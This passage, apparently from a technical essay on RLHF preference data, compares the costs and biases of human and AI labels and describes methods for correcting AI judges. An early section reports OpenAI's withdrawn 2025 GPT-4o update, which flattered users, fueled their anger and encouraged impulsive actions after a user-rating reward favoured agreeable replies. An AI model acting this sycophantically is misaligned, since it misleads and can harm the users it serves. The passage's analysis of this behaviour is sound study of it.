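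The policies were small, and the time limits made checking difficult. More time or better tools would probably have exposed some of the errors. But preference labelers often work quickly too, and many have less reason to find the right answer than evaluators who earn a bonus for it.

A similar failure occurred on a much larger scale in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and started to withdraw it four days later because it was too sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes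 that the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favor agreeable responses.

Even a small weight on such a signal could have a large effect. Suppose user ratings favor a flattering reply by 1 point and have a weight of 0.1 in the total reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, they would multiply the odds of the flattering reply by 2.7. OpenAI did not publish its weights or measurements of each change's effect, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also said that the model's memory of past conversations may have contributed in some cases. The account is therefore good evidence that human feedback can carry a bias into a product, but it does not show how much of the bias came from the ratings alone.

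OpenAI's tests before release missed the same problem as the ratings. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, and the standard automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

Whether those users were biased depends on the goal. If it was to produce replies that people like when they read them, the ratings may have been accurate. But OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, and by that standard the ratings erred in a consistent direction. A larger trial would only have confirmed that users liked the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI said after withdrawing the model that it would add one.

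## Choosing a label source for a given budget

Lambert puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and the price of an AI label at less than a cent. A fixed budget therefore buys at least 100 times as many AI labels as human ones. This is a strong argument for AI labels, but bias also matters, because biased labels can stop improving a model long before the money runs out.

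### What a label costs

A human label costs roughly the annotator's hourly pay multiplied by the time the judgement takes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid Prolific workers about $12 an hour to check TikTok comments for hate speech. Each label cost $0.083, or about 25 seconds of work. Comparing two long answers could easily take five minutes, which would cost $1 at the same rate.

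Experts cost much more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had legal experts score model-written work and compare it in pairs. It valued some of their time at $1,000 an hour and the rest at $125, an average of about $16 per judgement.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large preference dataset for reward models, reports lower prices. It had fewer than 20 annotators, who spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Some of the researchers labeled pairs without pay, so a team that has to pay everyone might spend more.

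Discarding annotations raises the price of each usable one. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) used crowdworkers to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. The crowdworkers cost $0.41 per example, but the researchers kept only some workers' answers, which raised the price per usable example to $0.93. Local students cost $0.69 and ended up cheaper. NVIDIA's team discarded about half of the annotations for HelpSteer2, which would double the price of each one kept.

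| Labeler and task | Price per label | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, hate speech | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Frontier model, preference | Under $0.01 | Lambert |
| Crowdworkers, hate speech | $0.083 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Trained annotators, preference | $0.10–$0.70 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Crowdworkers, pronouns, usable answers only | $0.93 | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
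| People, preference | $1 to over $10 | Lambert |
| Legal experts, scores and preferences | About $16 | *JudgmentBench* |

An AI label's price depends on how much text the judge reads and writes. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, one vote on a helpfulness pair used about 280 input and 390 output tokens. It cost $0.0003, almost three quarters of which was for output. A judge that wrote 4,000 tokens at $10 per million would cost 4 cents per vote, more than a hundred times as much.

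Human labels also take longer to arrive. The Skywork team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week, so 100,000 would take 33 to 50 weeks. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a GPT-4o judge worked about 15 times faster than people, and a team can run many copies at once. Delay matters because the policy may have changed by the time the labels arrive.

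Large human datasets usually require a contract with a vendor. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes a typical contract as costing about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. Vendors have limited capacity and favor well-known customers with big budgets, so a small team may be unable to buy good human labels at the usual price.

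### More votes or more pairs

An extra vote on a pair costs as much as a first vote on a new pair, and labeling new pairs is usually better for training. Under the simple model of Anthropic's 2022 data, one crowdworker is right 75.5% of the time and a majority of three about 85%. If the information in a label with error rate $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, a single label carries 0.26 times as much information as an error-free label, and a majority of three carries 0.49 times as much. Three single labels on different pairs then carry 0.78 times as much, which is about 1.6 times the information from three votes on one pair. Voting is more useful for a test set, where each label has to be right.

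The same reasoning applies to AI judges. Banerjee and colleagues used 32 votes per pair, and a single vote on helpfulness matched the majority 91.9% of the time. If we treat the other 8.1% as random flips, single votes would need about 1.4 times as many pairs to give the same information. But a pair with one vote would have cost about $0.0005, including the text, compared with $0.0102 for a pair with 32. The team could probably have collected equally informative data for about a fifteenth of the price.

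### Pricing the crossover

In the earlier example of a 60% preference rate, matching an AI judge took 96 unbiased human labels if the judge was off by 5 points and 600 if it was off by 2. At $1.30 each, those labels cost about $125 and $780. At an expert's price of $16, they cost about $1,500 and $9,600.

These sums for human labels are small because they cover only a single preference rate. Learning 1,000 independent quantities would cost about $125,000 and $780,000 respectively, at $1.30 per label. Any bias in the human labels would raise these costs or make a match impossible.

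Measuring the judge's bias also costs money. If the judge and the reference labels disagree on 20% of pairs, it takes about 320 reference labels to distinguish a 5-point bias from chance, more than three times the 96 labels that would have replaced the judge. A team that needs only one preference rate might as well collect human labels. A judge saves money when the team can measure its bias once and then use the judge on thousands of different pairs.

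### One budget spent two ways

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI labels at equal cost. They trained three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarization. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses in a dataset, then trained on the preference pairs with DPO. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' responses with reference responses on 2,048 test prompts.

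The human data came from four existing datasets. Anthropic's conversations, HelpSteer3 and the Reddit-based Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) covered helpfulness, and OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons covered summarization. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model generated the prompts and both responses, and Qwen3 32B labeled each pair by majority vote, with the response order randomized.

The researchers priced human data at $1.30 per pair, based on a 2022 Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Synthetic pairs cost $0.0102 each for helpfulness and $0.0194 each for summarization. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data and $2,112 of the $2,124 spent on summarization.

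The researchers tested synthetic and human data at budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and also tested human data at $13,000. Synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every budget where they tested both. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the helpfulness win rate leveled off for Llama and Qwen, and for Olmo it fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000.

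HelpSteer3 became competitive only at $13,000. There it passed the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarization, human data never caught up. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. For Qwen, a little human data made the summaries worse:

| Human-labeled pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate, summarization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
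| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

SHP was the worst human source. Models trained on it ended up below the untrained baseline in all three families. SHP infers preferences from Reddit scores instead of asking people to compare responses. A comment counts as preferred if it was written later than another comment on the same post but received a higher score. Scores reflect jokes and visibility as well as helpfulness. Limiting the data to four question-and-answer forums, one pair per post and large score differences did not close the gap. Training on SHP also teaches a model to write like a forum commenter. The result is a good reason to check how a "human" dataset was made, but it is weak evidence about labels from paid annotators.

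### How far the result supports AI labels

The experiment is useful to anyone with a few hundred dollars to spend on labels, but it is much weaker evidence that AI labels are as good as human labels, let alone better.

At equal budgets, synthetic data had an advantage on helpfulness mostly because the same money bought far more of it. The cheapest synthetic dataset cost $100 and had about 9,800 pairs, almost as many as the most expensive human dataset, which had 10,000 pairs and cost $13,000. At around that size, the human data from HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, even though that result could come from a larger dataset.

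This also makes the early saturation harder to interpret. Synthetic data leveled off somewhere between 10,000 and 98,000 pairs, but the helpfulness runs on human data stopped at 10,000, so human data might level off in the same range. HelpSteer3 also has no tier between $1,000 and $13,000, so the crossover for Llama and Qwen could lie well below $13,000.

The smaller human budgets bought only 76 to 769 pairs. With batches of 16 and two passes through the data, 76 pairs give about ten updates in each stage of training, so a failure at that size is weak evidence about the labels.

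The synthetic and human-labeled data differed in prompts and responses as well as labels, and the models were trained to imitate the preferred responses before DPO. In summarization, the synthetic responses came from a recent instruction-tuned model, while the human-labeled summaries dated from 2020. A model could easily learn to write better summaries from the newer examples, whichever source had labeled them. Olmo and Llama started with summarization win rates near zero, so much of their improvement probably came from learning to write a summary at all. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* kept the response pairs fixed, so its comparison is better evidence about labels.

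An AI judge did the scoring, and its instructions may have favored the synthetic data on summarization. The judge had to treat conciseness as a requirement and compare coverage and accuracy only between summaries that met it. Models trained on synthetic data averaged 92 tokens per summary, compared with 213 for models trained on TL;DR. The researchers argue that length is unlikely to explain the synthetic data's success because its outputs were shorter. That makes sense for judges biased toward long answers, but this judge had instructions to prefer short ones.

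The paper's reliability checks also support the helpfulness results better than the summarization results. Two of the researchers labeled 50 comparisons per task:

| Comparison | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling judge's single votes with its own majority | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| Researcher 1 with researcher 2 | 80% (κ 0.58) | 60% (κ 0.21) |
| Researcher 1 with scoring judge | 72% (κ 0.43) | 78% (κ 0.56) |
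| Researcher 2 with scoring judge | 76% (κ 0.50) | 66% (κ 0.30) |
| Scoring judge with a second AI judge | 84% (κ 0.44) | 66% (κ 0.30) |

On summarization, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so their agreement set a low standard for the judge. The table also doesn't compare the labeling judge with people. We know that Qwen3 32B repeated its verdicts, but not how biased its labels were.

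The last uncertainty is the price of human data. Varying it between $1.00 and $1.60 per pair did not change the conclusions, but real prices vary much more. At Skywork's lowest price of $0.10, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic budget. At $10, they would cost $100,000. HelpSteer3 used several annotators per pair, so $1.30 is probably too low for its data.

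A team with less than $1,000 that would pay at least $1 per human label should still start with synthetic data, because it couldn't buy enough human labels to train on. The experiment doesn't show which source is better for larger budgets.

### What developers report using

Human and AI labels both appear in published training recipes. The research institute Ai2 trained its open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 with DPO on synthetic preference pairs. NVIDIA has kept using human labels from its HelpSteer datasets, alongside feedback from language models.

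NVIDIA's recent reports show how human and AI labels can be combined. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The team constructed most of the others by pairing a good response from a weaker model with a deliberately bad one from a stronger model. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model that writes out its reasoning, using HelpSteer3, votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which compares every pair of responses that the policy samples for a prompt. This setup uses human labels to train the judge, which then supplies the comparisons for training the policy.

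Other developers rely on human labels that someone else collected. *Rufus-Air* (2026) commissioned no new annotation. It used the prompts but not the human labels from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and took its rewards from an open Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Skywork's developers had people verify up to 500,000 pairs for that model, and report that fully automatic curation did not give satisfactory results.

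The leading companies publish much less about their preference data. Lambert says these companies see human data as a competitive advantage, but outsiders can't easily check whether it is one because contracts with vendors often restrict the data's release. He also reports that Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within eight months of launching a service that tests models for businesses. Companies evidently pay a lot for human preferences in evaluation, but that doesn't show they need them for training.

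### A procedure for choosing

A team can't tell from published comparisons which source is better for its own task. On notes summarizing customer support cases, GPT-4o matched an expert's labels better than the majority vote of three human labels did on almost every measure. On Skywork's verified preference pairs, people working without AI tools matched the reference labels more often than language models did, by 81% to 75% on objective questions and 76% to 63% on subjective ones. The reference labels came from the project's own annotators, which may have raised the human scores.

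A team can measure how two label sources differ on its own data in four steps: name the target preference, have both sources label a small shared sample, estimate noise and bias, and compare costs. Suppose a team has $30,000 to train an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and it chooses a pharmacist's preference as the target. A label costs $16 from a pharmacist, $1.30 from a crowdworker and $0.01 from an AI judge.

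The team draws 300 pairs from the prompts and responses it plans to train on. One pharmacist labels each pair, and a second labels 100 of them. Two crowdworkers label every pair, and the judge labels every pair twice. The team randomizes the order of the responses for each label, much as *Judging the Judges* did for its human annotators. The labels cost about $7,200, including $6,400 for the pharmacists.

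When two pharmacists label the same pair, they agree 85% of the time. Under the simple model of independent errors, each is right about 92% of the time. For any label source, we can use the same model and the rate at which two of its labels on the same pair agree to predict how often the source would match a pharmacist if all its errors were noise. If it matches less often than predicted, the shortfall comes from errors that repeat.

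| | Crowdworkers | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels from the source agree | 70% | 94% |
| Match with pharmacist if errors were only noise | 76% | 89% |
| Actual match with pharmacist | 62% | 80% |
| Disagreements in which the source chose the longer response | 80 of 114 | 36 of 60 |
| Net lean toward longer responses | 15 points | 4 points |

Both sources make errors that repeat, but only the crowdworkers' errors clearly share a pattern. A split at least as uneven as the judge's 36 to 24 would occur by chance about one time in six. The team should repeat the measurements in the last two rows for other features, such as confidence and formatting, and for each of its main kinds of prompt.

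At this stage, the team could also try to improve the judge. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge approved 43% of the cases that people had rejected. Adding a sentence that asked for conservative judgements raised its kappa with the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48, and switching to GPT-5.5 gave 0.59. Both changes cost far less than new human labels. A team that tries several prompts should test the best one on pairs it didn't use to choose the prompt, since the best score among several is partly due to luck.

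Crowdworkers are more biased than the judge and cost 130 times as much, so the team can rule them out. If the judge's bias is 4 points, estimating one preference rate as accurately as the judge does takes 150 pharmacist labels, or $2,400. The remaining $22,800 would cover fewer than ten such estimates. Even if the bias were 9 points, roughly the top of the margin of error, the money would cover only about 48. A reward model has to learn far more preference rates than that, so the judge should label most of the data.

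Suppose the team had instead chosen the average user as its target, and the crowdworkers represent those users well. The crowdworkers' preference for longer responses is then part of the target, and the judge is biased by 11 points in the other direction. About 20 crowdworker labels, costing $26, estimate one preference rate as accurately as the judge does. The team no longer needs pharmacists, so its budget covers about 1,100 of these estimates.

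Nobody knows whether a reward model has to learn more or fewer than 1,100 independent quantities, so the team can't use the calculation to choose a label source here. It could spend $6,500 on crowdworker labels for 5,000 pairs, have the judge label the same pairs, and train one reward model on each set of labels. The team could then check which model better predicts the choices of users who labeled none of the training data.

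## Combining human and AI labels

The team in the medicines example can train on both human and AI labels. It has 300 pairs labelled by both a pharmacist and the judge, and it can use them to improve the judge's labels on every other pair. Researchers have tried to do this by sending selected pairs to people, showing the judge examples of human decisions, subtracting the judge's average error, or changing how much each label counts.

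All of these methods need trusted labels because, as with length earlier, a judge's comparisons alone can't show how much of its preference comes from quality and how much from bias. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a method presented as separating the two from comparisons alone assumes how much comes from each.

The paper offers two solutions. One is to use a few trusted labels to test the assumption for a particular judge, feature and task. The other is to show the judge the same content in two forms, so that only presentation can explain its choice. This needs no human labels, but someone still has to decide that presentation should not affect the choice.

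The trusted labels must also represent the target preference. If the team corrected its judge with crowdworkers' labels instead of pharmacists', it would replace a small bias toward long responses with a larger one.

### Sending selected pairs to people

Routing means having people label only the pairs they are likely to label more accurately than the judge. Suppose half of a dataset's pairs are easy and half are hard. The judge is wrong on 5% of the easy pairs and 35% of the hard ones, while people are wrong on 10% of each.

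| Who labels the pairs | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Judge only | 20% |
| People label a random half | 15% |
| People only | 10% |
| People label the hard half | 7.5% |

Routing beats using people for every pair here because the judge makes fewer errors than people do on the easy pairs. Sending a pair to people helps only when they are less likely than the judge to get it wrong, so difficulty alone is a poor guide to which pairs to send. If people were wrong on 35% of the hard pairs, as the judge is, sending them those pairs would not reduce errors. A team that sends people every pair its judge is unsure about may therefore spend money on close calls that people can't settle reliably either.

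*RLTHF* (2025) uses a reward model to choose which labels people check. A general-purpose language model first labels the whole dataset from written instructions. The researchers train a reward model on those labels, then use the rewards it gives the same pairs to identify a group of labels that are very likely wrong and a group that are very likely right. People correct labels in the first group, the researchers retrain the reward model, and the cycle repeats. The paper reports that this matched the quality of fully human-labeled data with much less than half of the human work.

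This method, like the one Cho and colleagues use to reverse suspicious labels, works better for scattered mistakes than for bias. A reward model trained on biased labels learns the bias, so the biased labels will look correct.

A team can guard against this by also sending people a small random sample of the pairs that look fine. It needs such a sample anyway to measure the judge's error rate. In the example above, the judge is wrong on 35% of the routed pairs but only 20% of all pairs, so using the routed pairs alone would greatly overstate its error rate. If people label every suspicious pair and one in 50 of the rest, each sampled pair from the rest has to count 50 times in the estimate.

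### Guiding AI labels with verified examples

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses verified human labels to direct AI labeling on a much larger scale. Its developers gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after two stages of curation.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and accumulated about a million pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a response, and a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators then verified a small part of the data under a strict protocol that required them to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult language models on other questions but had to make the final decision themselves, so the trusted labels are human judgements made with a lot of AI help.

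Each round had three steps:

1. The developers trained a reward model on the AI-labeled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones.
2. For each verified pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose: four at 60% confidence and one at 90%.
3. For each retrieved pair, they looked up similar human-verified pairs and showed these, with their labels, to several language models as examples. Each model voted repeatedly, and the developers combined the votes within and then across models.

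*RLTHF* uses the reward model to find labels that don't fit the other AI labels. Skywork's developers instead looked for cases where the reward model contradicted people's judgments. They could therefore find an error that all the AI labels shared, as long as some verified pairs exposed it.

The second stage used no further human labels. The developers used the best reward model from the first stage to check the remaining public pairs, and kept a pair without relabeling if the model was confident enough in the existing label. They also used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified data, to help select pairs. Filtering by agreement with a reward model tends to preserve that model's biases. The second model gives some protection against biases from AI labels, but not against the annotators' biases.

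The table compares some of the resulting models with earlier ones. The two middle columns come from PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, which tests agreement with human votes separately from the ability to pick correct answers. The last column averages seven benchmarks.

| Model | Human preference | Correctness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's previous reward model, 8B | 62.2 | 62.5 | 69.1 |
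| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.7 | 67.1 | 70.4 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 64.2 | 64.4 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 65.3 | 68.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 70.6 | 75.1 | 79.3 |

The new 8-billion-parameter model scored 10 points higher on average than its predecessor of the same size and beat a model almost nine times as large. It improved on both human preference and correctness. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human guidance, because the new model also had a different base model and vastly more data. The developers say that ablation tests, which removed parts of the procedure, confirmed the value of both the human annotation and the scale.

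### Subtracting the judge's error

Xia and colleagues correct the training loss instead of the labels. Let $\ell(Z)$ be the DPO loss on a pair with its human label and $\ell(\hat Z)$ the loss on the same pair with its AI label. Averaging $\ell(\hat Z)$ over $N$ AI-labeled pairs gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. It is wrong by the average of $\ell(\hat Z) - \ell(Z)$, which one can measure on $n$ pairs that have both labels. Their method, debiased DPO (DDPO), subtracts this measured gap:

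$$L_{\text{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labeled}} \ell(\hat Z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both labels}} w_i\big[\ell(\hat Z_i) - \ell(Z_i)\big]$$

Suppose first that both sets come from the same pool, so that every $w_i$ is 1. In expectation, the two AI losses cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat Z)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat Z)] + \mathbb{E}[\ell(Z)] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(Z)]$$

What remains is the loss that human labels would give, however biased the judge is.

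The term in brackets is simpler than it looks. Let $h$ be the gap between the policy's implied scores for the first and second response. If the labels agree, the bracket is zero. If the judge chose the first response and the person chose the second, it equals

$$-\log\sigma(h) + \log\sigma(-h) = -h.$$

Subtracting this adds $h$ to the loss, which pushes the policy toward the person's choice.

For a small numerical case, suppose every pair has a longer and a shorter response, and the policy has only one thing to learn: the gap $h$ in favor of the longer one. The judge picks the longer response 70% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. On the doubly labeled pairs, the average gap in loss is then $-0.15h$, and the corrected loss is

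$$L(h) = -0.7\log\sigma(h) - 0.3\log\sigma(-h) + 0.15h.$$

| Value of $h$ | Loss on AI labels | Correction | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (a 70% preference) | 0.611 | +0.127 | 0.738 |
| 0.20 (a 55% preference) | 0.658 | +0.030 | 0.688 |

The AI labels alone favor the judge's value of 0.85. After the correction, the loss is lowest at 0.20, which is what people prefer.

A real policy is far more flexible than this one. For a single pair on which the labels disagree, the added $h$ has no lower limit, so a policy that memorized the doubly labeled pairs could keep lowering its loss without learning anything general about people's preferences. The paper's theory rules this out by limiting how complex the policy can be.

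The weights $w_i$ are for cases where the doubly labeled responses came from a different model than the AI-labeled ones. A pair counts for more if the model that wrote the AI-labeled responses would have been more likely to write it. The weights are ratios of probabilities, which can become extreme with long texts. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under one model, the whole response is about 17,000 times more likely. A team can avoid the problem by drawing its doubly labeled pairs at random from the pool it wants to train on.

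### What more labels of each kind buy

Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much reward the DDPO policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Apart from a constant, it is

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\lVert\hat w - w\rVert\right).$$

Here $v$ measures how complex the policy can be, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on certain probabilities. The last term comes from error in estimating the weights, and disappears if the weights are known.

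The judge's bias leaves no permanent error in this bound. Adding AI labels shrinks only the first term, and adding human labels shrinks only the second, so AI labels can't make up for a shortage of human ones. Halving the disagreement rate shrinks the second term as much as doubling the number of human labels does.

Suppose a team has 100,000 AI labels and 2,000 human ones, the disagreement rate is 20%, and the bound's hidden constants are equal. The second term is then about three times the first. Spending another $1,000 on AI labels at a cent each would double their number and lower the bound by 7%. The same money would buy about 770 human labels at $1.30 each and lower the bound by 11%. Human labels are therefore the better purchase here, even though each costs 130 times as much.

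### Random flips do not test a correction for bias

In the main DDPO experiments, Xia and colleagues started with correct labels and flipped 40% of them at random to imitate an AI judge. They then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. They trained small policies, with 125 million parameters for writing positive film reviews and 1.5 billion for summarization and dialogue.

These flips are bias under the paper's definition but noise under the one used here, because they don't favor any kind of response. The experiments therefore show that DDPO copes with noisy labels, but they don't test whether it removes a bias toward length or formatting.

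A further experiment used a real judge, Qwen3 1.7B, for the AI labels. The larger Qwen3 30B stood in for people and also scored the policies. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows win rates against the starting model for reviews and against reference responses for the other tasks.

| Task | Source of wrong labels | DPO on the mixture | DDPO | DPO on correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
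| Film reviews | Random flips | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| Summarization | Random flips | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55% | 67% | 68% |
| Dialogue | Weaker judge | 72% | 79% | 84% |

With random flips, DDPO closed 77% to 92% of the gap between the mixture and correct labels. With the real judge it closed 60%, which is still a clear improvement. But a language model from the same family as the judge stood in for people in this test, so the two may share biases that the test couldn't detect.

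The researchers also tested a second method, DIPO, which corrects an estimate of how often people would prefer the policy's responses. This time Qwen3 30B served as the biased judge and gpt-oss-20b stood in for people. The correction raised the win rate on summarization from 78% to 79%. Also giving the trusted labels extra weight raised it to 82%, so most of the gain came from the weighting.

### How many human labels a judge can save

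A correction can remove bias and still be too noisy to be worth using. Suppose a team wants to estimate how often people prefer the longer response, and the true rate is close to half. Each human label then has a variance of about 0.25. In the subtraction method, each doubly labeled pair contributes 0 if the labels agree and plus or minus 1 if they don't, so the variance of these contributions is about equal to the disagreement rate. If the judge and people disagree on more than 25% of pairs, the corrected estimate is noisier than one from the human labels alone.

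Roughly the same threshold applies to DDPO at the start of training, when the policy's implied scores don't yet favor either response. The AI labels disagreed with the correct ones on 40% of pairs in the main DDPO experiments and 38% with the real judge. Training on the human-labeled fifth alone might therefore have worked better than DDPO. The paper's tables compare DDPO with training on the full mixture and on a fully correct dataset, but not with training on that fifth alone.

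Using only a fraction of the judge's signal avoids the problem. With unlimited AI labels and the best fraction, a team needs $1 - \rho^2$ times as many human labels as it would without the judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. If both sources choose each response half the time, $\rho$ equals Cohen's kappa.

| Judge matches people | Kappa | Labels needed, full subtraction | Labels needed, best fraction |
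|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.36 | 128% | 87% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 80% | 64% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 60% | 51% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 20% | 19% |

A judge that matches people 85% of the time, about the best result on MT-Bench, reduces the number of human labels needed by only half. Much of this limit comes from noise in the human labels. Even a perfect judge would reduce the number by just 44% if noise meant it matched a single human label 83% of the time, as in the earlier summarization example.

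*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90% of its answers. The judge is most useful if all of its mistakes are rejections of correct answers. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.44, so 556 trusted labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 1,000 trusted labels alone. If half of the judge's mistakes are instead acceptances of wrong answers, the squared correlation is only about 0.2, and the team needs 800 trusted labels. If the model and the judge both have accuracy $p$, the largest possible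 saving in trusted labels is $1 - 1/(2p)$, which approaches one half as $p$ approaches 1.

In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the theory allows. The limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge, and doesn't apply when a strong judge evaluates a weaker model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) identifies when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, and finds the largest advantage when the judge is accurate and the win rate is near 50%.

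The limit also applies only when the team wants an unbiased estimate. When trusted labels are scarce, leaving a small bias uncorrected can be better. In the medicines example, the judge disagreed with a pharmacist on 20% of the 300 pairs and leaned toward longer responses by 4 points. The estimate of that lean has a standard error of about 2.6 points. For a type of question with only 30 pairs, it would be about 8 points, so a correction for that type would probably add more error than it removed.

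### Estimating an error rate for each label

Subtraction corrects an average over many pairs, but some labels are more likely to be wrong than others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate error rate for each label. It uses ratings of single responses, such as likes, instead of comparisons.

Let $\mu$ be the chance that a good response gets a bad rating, and $\nu$ the chance that a bad response gets a good one. Both can differ from response to response. If $\ell_1$ is the loss for a good rating and $\ell_0$ the loss for a bad one, the method replaces them with

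$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

With $\mu = 0.3$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a good rating gives a loss of $1.5\ell_1 - 0.5\ell_0$, and a bad rating gives about $1.17\ell_0 - 0.17\ell_1$. A truly good response gets the first loss 70% of the time and the second 30%. Its average loss is exactly $\ell_1$, the loss a correct rating would give.

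Estimating $\mu$ and $\nu$ is the hard part, because each response has only one rating. Pan and colleagues use a small set of correct ratings to train a neural network that estimates error rates for every response. They use these estimates to work out what the true ratings would be, and adjust the network so that the recovered ratings more closely match the correct ones on similar responses. They measure the match with an optimal transport distance, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one collection of rated responses into the other.

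The researchers tested this on three datasets. They kept 5% of the training ratings correct and corrupted the rest at rates that depended on the response. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in the true ratings that the reward model explains. A negative value means predicting the average rating for every response would have been more accurate.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
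|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Allowing the error rate to vary made a large difference, but CleanRM's lead over the best competitor was small on UltraFeedback. CleanRM had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, though several other methods had a lower average absolute error. Policies trained with its reward models were also safer. On the safety test HarmBench, a Qwen3 8B policy scored 0.79, compared with 0.67 without correction and 0.75 for the best competitor.

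This is a better test of patterned errors than random flips, because some responses were much more likely than others to get a wrong rating. But the corruption rates came from another reward model, so the errors may be easier to predict than those of real people or judges. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to preference pairs for future work.

### Learning how much each label should count

Weighting makes wrong labels count for less without correcting them. In the earlier example, a judge chose the longer response in 70 of 100 pairs, and people would have chosen it in 55. If each of those 70 labels counts about half as much as each of the other 30, the weighted share of labels favoring the longer response falls to 55%.

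*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* describes a way to learn such weights from a small set of trusted pairs, called the target set. Every training pair starts with a weight of 1. The method trains a reward model for part of a run and calculates how a slight change in each pair's weight would have changed the loss on the target set. It then raises the weights of pairs that helped and lowers the weights of pairs that hurt, if necessary to zero. Training then continues with the new weights. A full run typically repeats this 10 times, and the researchers use several runs.

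They applied the method to pairs from Chatbot Arena. One dataset had 45,000 pairs with human votes, and another had 110,000 different pairs labeled by Gemini 3 Flash. The target set had 3,000 pairs with difficult, specialized prompts. The researchers measured the Bradley–Terry loss of 0.5-billion-parameter reward models on 547 more pairs of the same kind.

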